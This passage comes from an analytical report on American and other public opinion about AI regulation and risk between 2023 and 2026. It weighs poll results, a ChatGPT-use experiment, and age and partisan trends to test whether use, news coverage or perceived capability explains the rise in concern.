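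Independent pollsters and campaigners now report similar majorities for safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the open letter, found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

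The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that mandatory safety standards were the most popular option in every choice that included them. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails, and that 72% of each supported mandatory safety tests before release. Overall, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 62% who were mainly concerned in July 2023, so the institute's polls show no increase in concern. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (AI Policy Institute) reports that 81% of voters in competitive Senate and House races preferred guardrails and no more than 8% preferred no regulation. Because few people want no regulation at all, a choice between guardrails and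 no regulation shows little about how much regulation they want.

### Do the polls overstate demand?

Question wording probably affects how much support polls find for regulation, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding proposal. The AIMS survey offers a rare measure of this tendency. When asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% of respondents said they did. When asked whether they opposed it, 37% said they did. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least eight points must come from the question wording.

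Many answers may also be shallow. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on an unfamiliar subject can produce "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot. It found that 72% worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) noted that fewer than 1% called AI the country's most important issue. Even in September 2026, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about, according to a poll reported by Gold. The poll was for a group launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against.

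Many respondents to Ipsos's April 2023 poll supported strict measures without wanting much government involvement. While 74% supported licences for AI developers, only 38% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, and 49% wanted a minor one. In a June Ipsos poll, 72% said they didn't trust the federal government to regulate AI.

Majorities still supported regulation or a pause when pollsters mentioned opposing views or the cost. YouGov and Rethink Priorities both found majorities for a pause after presenting opponents' views. In another Ipsos poll, from April 2023, 75% thought unchecked development was a bigger risk than regulation slowing AI down, and 21% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac University told respondents that safety standards might slow development, and only 9% were opposed. People who give AI a low priority can still support regulating it, just as they can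 want safe medicines without voting on the issue. By May 2026, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Support is much more divided when pollsters ask who should oversee AI. In late 2025, Fox News found that 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to do so, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A year later, the Harris Poll and HarrisX found that 74% favoured regulation by a bipartisan government agency, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).

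## Was it use of the product or belief in its capability?

By August 2023, many people had tried ChatGPT, nearly everyone had heard something about AI, and some well-known researchers had warned of human extinction. Any of these could have caused the rise in general concern, but each should have produced a different pattern in the polls.

If first-hand use drove concern, users' views should have changed most. If perceived capability (what people believe AI can do now or will be able to do) drove it, people who had never used a chatbot could also have become worried, and concern should follow those beliefs and keep rising as models improve. If news and warnings drove it, non-users' views should also have changed, and concern should ease when the warnings fade. These explanations overlap because much of the 2023 news was about how capable AI had become.

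### What use does to opinion

People who choose to use ChatGPT differ from people who don't, so comparing their opinions gives only weak evidence of the effect of using it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) avoided this problem in *Rage Against the Machine?* by running an experiment in July 2023. They recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts, then randomly assigned 504 to use it for three tasks and 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI.

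Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. People told to use ChatGPT were 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to think that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. They were no more worried about losing their own jobs.

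Everyone in the sample had an account, so most of the comparison group had probably seen what ChatGPT could do, although 23% of the sample said they never used it. Haslberger and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because complete beginners would have been more impressed. That's plausible, but people who had never opened an account may have been the most likely to dislike it. A bigger limitation is that the median respondent finished the whole survey in about 28 minutes, so the experiment measures the effect of a short and probably successful session. Months of use could have a different effect.

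A Danish study covered a longer period, but without random assignment. Researchers asked the same 5,899 people in spring 2022 and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. The share who thought so fell from 40% to 35%, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. By 2024, 20% had used ChatGPT. Opinion worsened among both users and non-users, but less among users. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who later used ChatGPT came to see net benefits, compared with 14% of those who didn't.

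Some of that difference probably existed before anyone used the product. In 2022, 62% of the future users already saw net benefits, compared with 35% of the others. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, but they had no data on what people had read or heard about AI. They found no evidence that using ChatGPT made opinion more or less favourable among people who already had a definite view in 2022. Without the statistical weights, unsure people who tried ChatGPT were more likely to move towards either net benefits or net risks, so use may partly have helped people make up their minds. The respondents were mostly older, about half had diabetes, and the question was only about healthcare. Even so, the study shows that opinion can worsen among people who have never used ChatGPT.

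Some ordinary polls seem to contradict the experiment. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But people who never used AI were also less concerned about some other possible causes of extinction, and chatbot use can hardly explain that difference. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the kind of people who used AI in early 2023, rather than an effect of using it. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar pattern for self-described knowledge of AI in late 2024, when 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone surveyed, according to MarketingProfs.

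People who use AI are more optimistic about its wider effects than people who don't. YouGov (2025) found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. YouGov (2026) found that in March 2026, 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects. This difference doesn't show that using AI makes people optimistic, because people who dislike AI may avoid it.

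First-hand use is a poor explanation for the rise in 2023. If a fifth of adults had used ChatGPT, and use made them ten points less likely to see AI as a threat, the national figure would have fallen by two points. The age pattern doesn't fit well either. YouGov (2026) found that younger Americans were more likely to have used AI, but between December 2022 and August 2023, general concern in Pew Research Center surveys rose 13 points among adults under 30 and 16 points among those 65 and over.

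### Did people hear more, or hear something worse?

Americans heard more about AI in 2023, but that alone can't explain why they became more concerned. The table shows Pew Research Center's results by how much people had heard about AI.

| Had heard about AI | Share of adults, December 2022 | Share of adults, August 2023 | More concerned than excited, December 2022 | More concerned than excited, August 2023 |
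|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 26% | 33% | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 59% | 56% | 39% | 58% |

In December, people who had heard a lot were less concerned (31%) than people who had heard a little (39%). Among everyone who had heard something, concern was (26 × 31 + 59 × 39) / 85, or 36.6%. By August, the share who had heard a lot had grown from 26% to 33%. If concern within each group had stayed at its December level, the overall figure would have fallen slightly, to (33 × 31 + 56 × 39) / 89, or 36.0%. It rose to 53.9%, so the whole increase came from higher concern within the groups.

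Including the people who had heard nothing, whose share fell from 15% to about 11%, barely changes this. The change in the mix would still have lowered concern slightly unless fewer than a quarter of that group had been concerned in December, and the overall total suggests that well over a quarter were.

The calculation assumes that each group's members stayed much the same, but some people who had heard only a little in December had heard a lot by August, and they may already have been worried when they joined the "a lot" group. These newcomers made up only about seven of the group's 33 percentage points, however. If nobody left the group and its original members kept their December views, concern in the group could have reached at most 46%, even if every newcomer was more concerned than excited. It actually reached 47%, so at least some people who already followed AI closely must have changed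 their minds.

They may have heard something more alarming. Pew Research Center asked how much people had heard, but not what they had heard. Someone who had heard a lot by August 2023 could have come across the open letter and the extinction statement, neither of which existed in December.

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested the influence of news more directly. They surveyed a panel of Dutch adults repeatedly in 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from the country's main newspapers and news sites. They estimated each person's exposure from the outlets they read and what those outlets published in the four weeks before each survey.

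News helped people find out about ChatGPT. By January or February 2023, 56% had heard of it. Among those who hadn't heard of it at one survey, the model predicts that 54% of people with high news exposure (one standard deviation above average) would hear of it by the next, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). But news exposure had no measurable effect on how large an impact people expected ChatGPT to have, or on whether they thought it would make society better or worse. Their views of its impact became slightly more positive during the year.

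This counts against the idea that steady newspaper coverage made opinion more negative, at least in the Netherlands. It is a weaker test of whether the warnings did. The researchers wanted to measure the effect of increasingly negative reporting, but the overall tone of the Dutch coverage was stable. Their search also required the word "ChatGPT", which would have excluded articles about AI and extinction that didn't name the product. And if an alarming story reaches almost everyone through television and conversation, heavy and light newspaper readers may react in the same way, so comparing them might not reveal the story's effect.

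### Beliefs about what AI can do

Some Americans did come to think AI was more capable. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes surveys by the sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena of nearly 500 adults in March 2021 and a similar number in April 2023. They asked whether it was possible to build a computer system that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and whether anyone should build it. Belief that it was possible rose. Respondents weakly favoured building it both times, with no statistically significant change.

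If believing in more powerful AI made people afraid of it, support for building it should have fallen. But the comparison is shaky, because Google closed the survey service that Jones and Skiena had used in 2021, and they moved to Prolific, where people sign up for paid studies. The change of platform could have created an apparent difference in opinion or hidden a real one. With samples this small, they could also have missed a fall in support of several points.

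*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AIMS survey, which used the same method to question 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 others in April and May 2023. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of how much current AI thinks analytically rose from 62.7 to 67.1, and the rating of how rational it is rose from 51.4 to 53.8. The share of respondents who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%.

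Perceived capability and fear of harm rose together, as the capability explanation predicts. But each survey sampled different people, so we can't tell whether those who became more impressed also became more afraid. News about AI could have caused both changes. Also, in the Stevens polls, Americans became much less optimistic about AI's benefits without becoming more likely to expect it to outsmart humans.

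It is also unclear whether ChatGPT itself impressed people. In mid-2023, Anthis and colleagues asked another sample about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Respondents rated these models 57.7 for analytical thinking, about nine points lower than AI in general. This gap would be surprising if using or reading about ChatGPT had been the main reason for the higher ratings.

### General concern from 2024 to 2026

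The years after 2023 provide another test, because AI models improved enormously. General concern did not rise. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports it at 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, the same as in August 2023. The question's wording had not changed since December 2022, and the margin of error for the latest survey was 1.8 points.

The total held steady, but the results for some age groups changed a lot. The table also shows how many people expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, a question Pew Research Center asked in 2024 and 2026.

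| Age | Concern, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% | 64% | 71% |
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Most people seem to have noticed that AI was improving. The share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that people expected AI to be able to do more of their work. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. These results weaken one defence of the capability explanation, which is that concern depends on what people believe about AI and most people may not have noticed the improvements.

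A better defence is that people who already said they were more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become far more worried without changing their answer. Answers to other questions did change. The share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, according to YouGov, while general concern barely moved between August 2024 and June 2025.

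The capability explanation still doesn't fit all the age groups. Among adults under 30, concern and expectations of job losses rose together after 2024, as it predicts. Among those aged 50 to 64, concern fell nine points even though expectations of job losses rose slightly. Both groups lived through the same improvements in AI, so something else must have affected how they felt about them.

Young adults' pessimism about AI could come from experience. Most say they use chatbots, and they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as to say they help it, according to Pew Research Center. Months of use might produce doubts that a half-hour experiment would miss. Young people are also starting their careers, and most expect AI to eliminate jobs, which could worry them whether or not they use it. Their pessimism goes beyond work. In February 2026, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI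 to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

In a separate series of polls, concern fell and then rose again. Gallup (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Semafor reports that nearly half of adults under 30 held this view in 2026. Concern fell between 2023 and 2025 while models were getting better, which is the opposite of what the capability explanation predicts.

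### Extinction concern from 2023 to 2026

Concern about extinction followed a similar course. The share who were concerned was 46% in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. MarketingProfs reported 36% from a late 2024 survey that used the same wording. YouGov found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the rise in 2025 is only just larger than chance would explain, but the ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be sampling error alone.

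That fall is hard to reconcile with the capability explanation, unless people got used to AI faster than it improved. The news explanation fits better, since fear of extinction fell as time passed after the open letter and the extinction statement. But general concern about AI did not fall in 2024. If the warnings of 2023 caused both increases, their effect on how people felt about AI in daily life must have lasted much longer than their effect on fear of extinction.

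Polling from early 2026 shows little change. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 2 April, 54% of Americans described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned, the same shares as a year earlier (YouGov, 2025). Another YouGov survey from early 2026 found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question did not specify AI, so the figure doesn't belong in the series.

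Fear of extinction appears to have risen by September 2026. Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The closest earlier figure is Monmouth's 55% from January 2023. The wordings differ, but 18 points is a large gap. YouGov's headline on that month's Economist/YouGov poll also points to an increase: *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

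Most of the change may have come from liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, their increase alone would add about five points to the national figure. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Before ChatGPT, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life.

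Better models can't explain this split on their own, since liberals and conservatives had access to the same ones. Differences in use could explain it only if use had changed very differently in the two groups, and none of these polls show that. More likely, liberals and conservatives heard different things about AI or trusted different people on the subject. More capable models may still have mattered by giving those people more to warn about. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of new warnings in September 2026. Some of that worry may be temporary, as Americans' worry about extinction in spring 2023 seems to have been.
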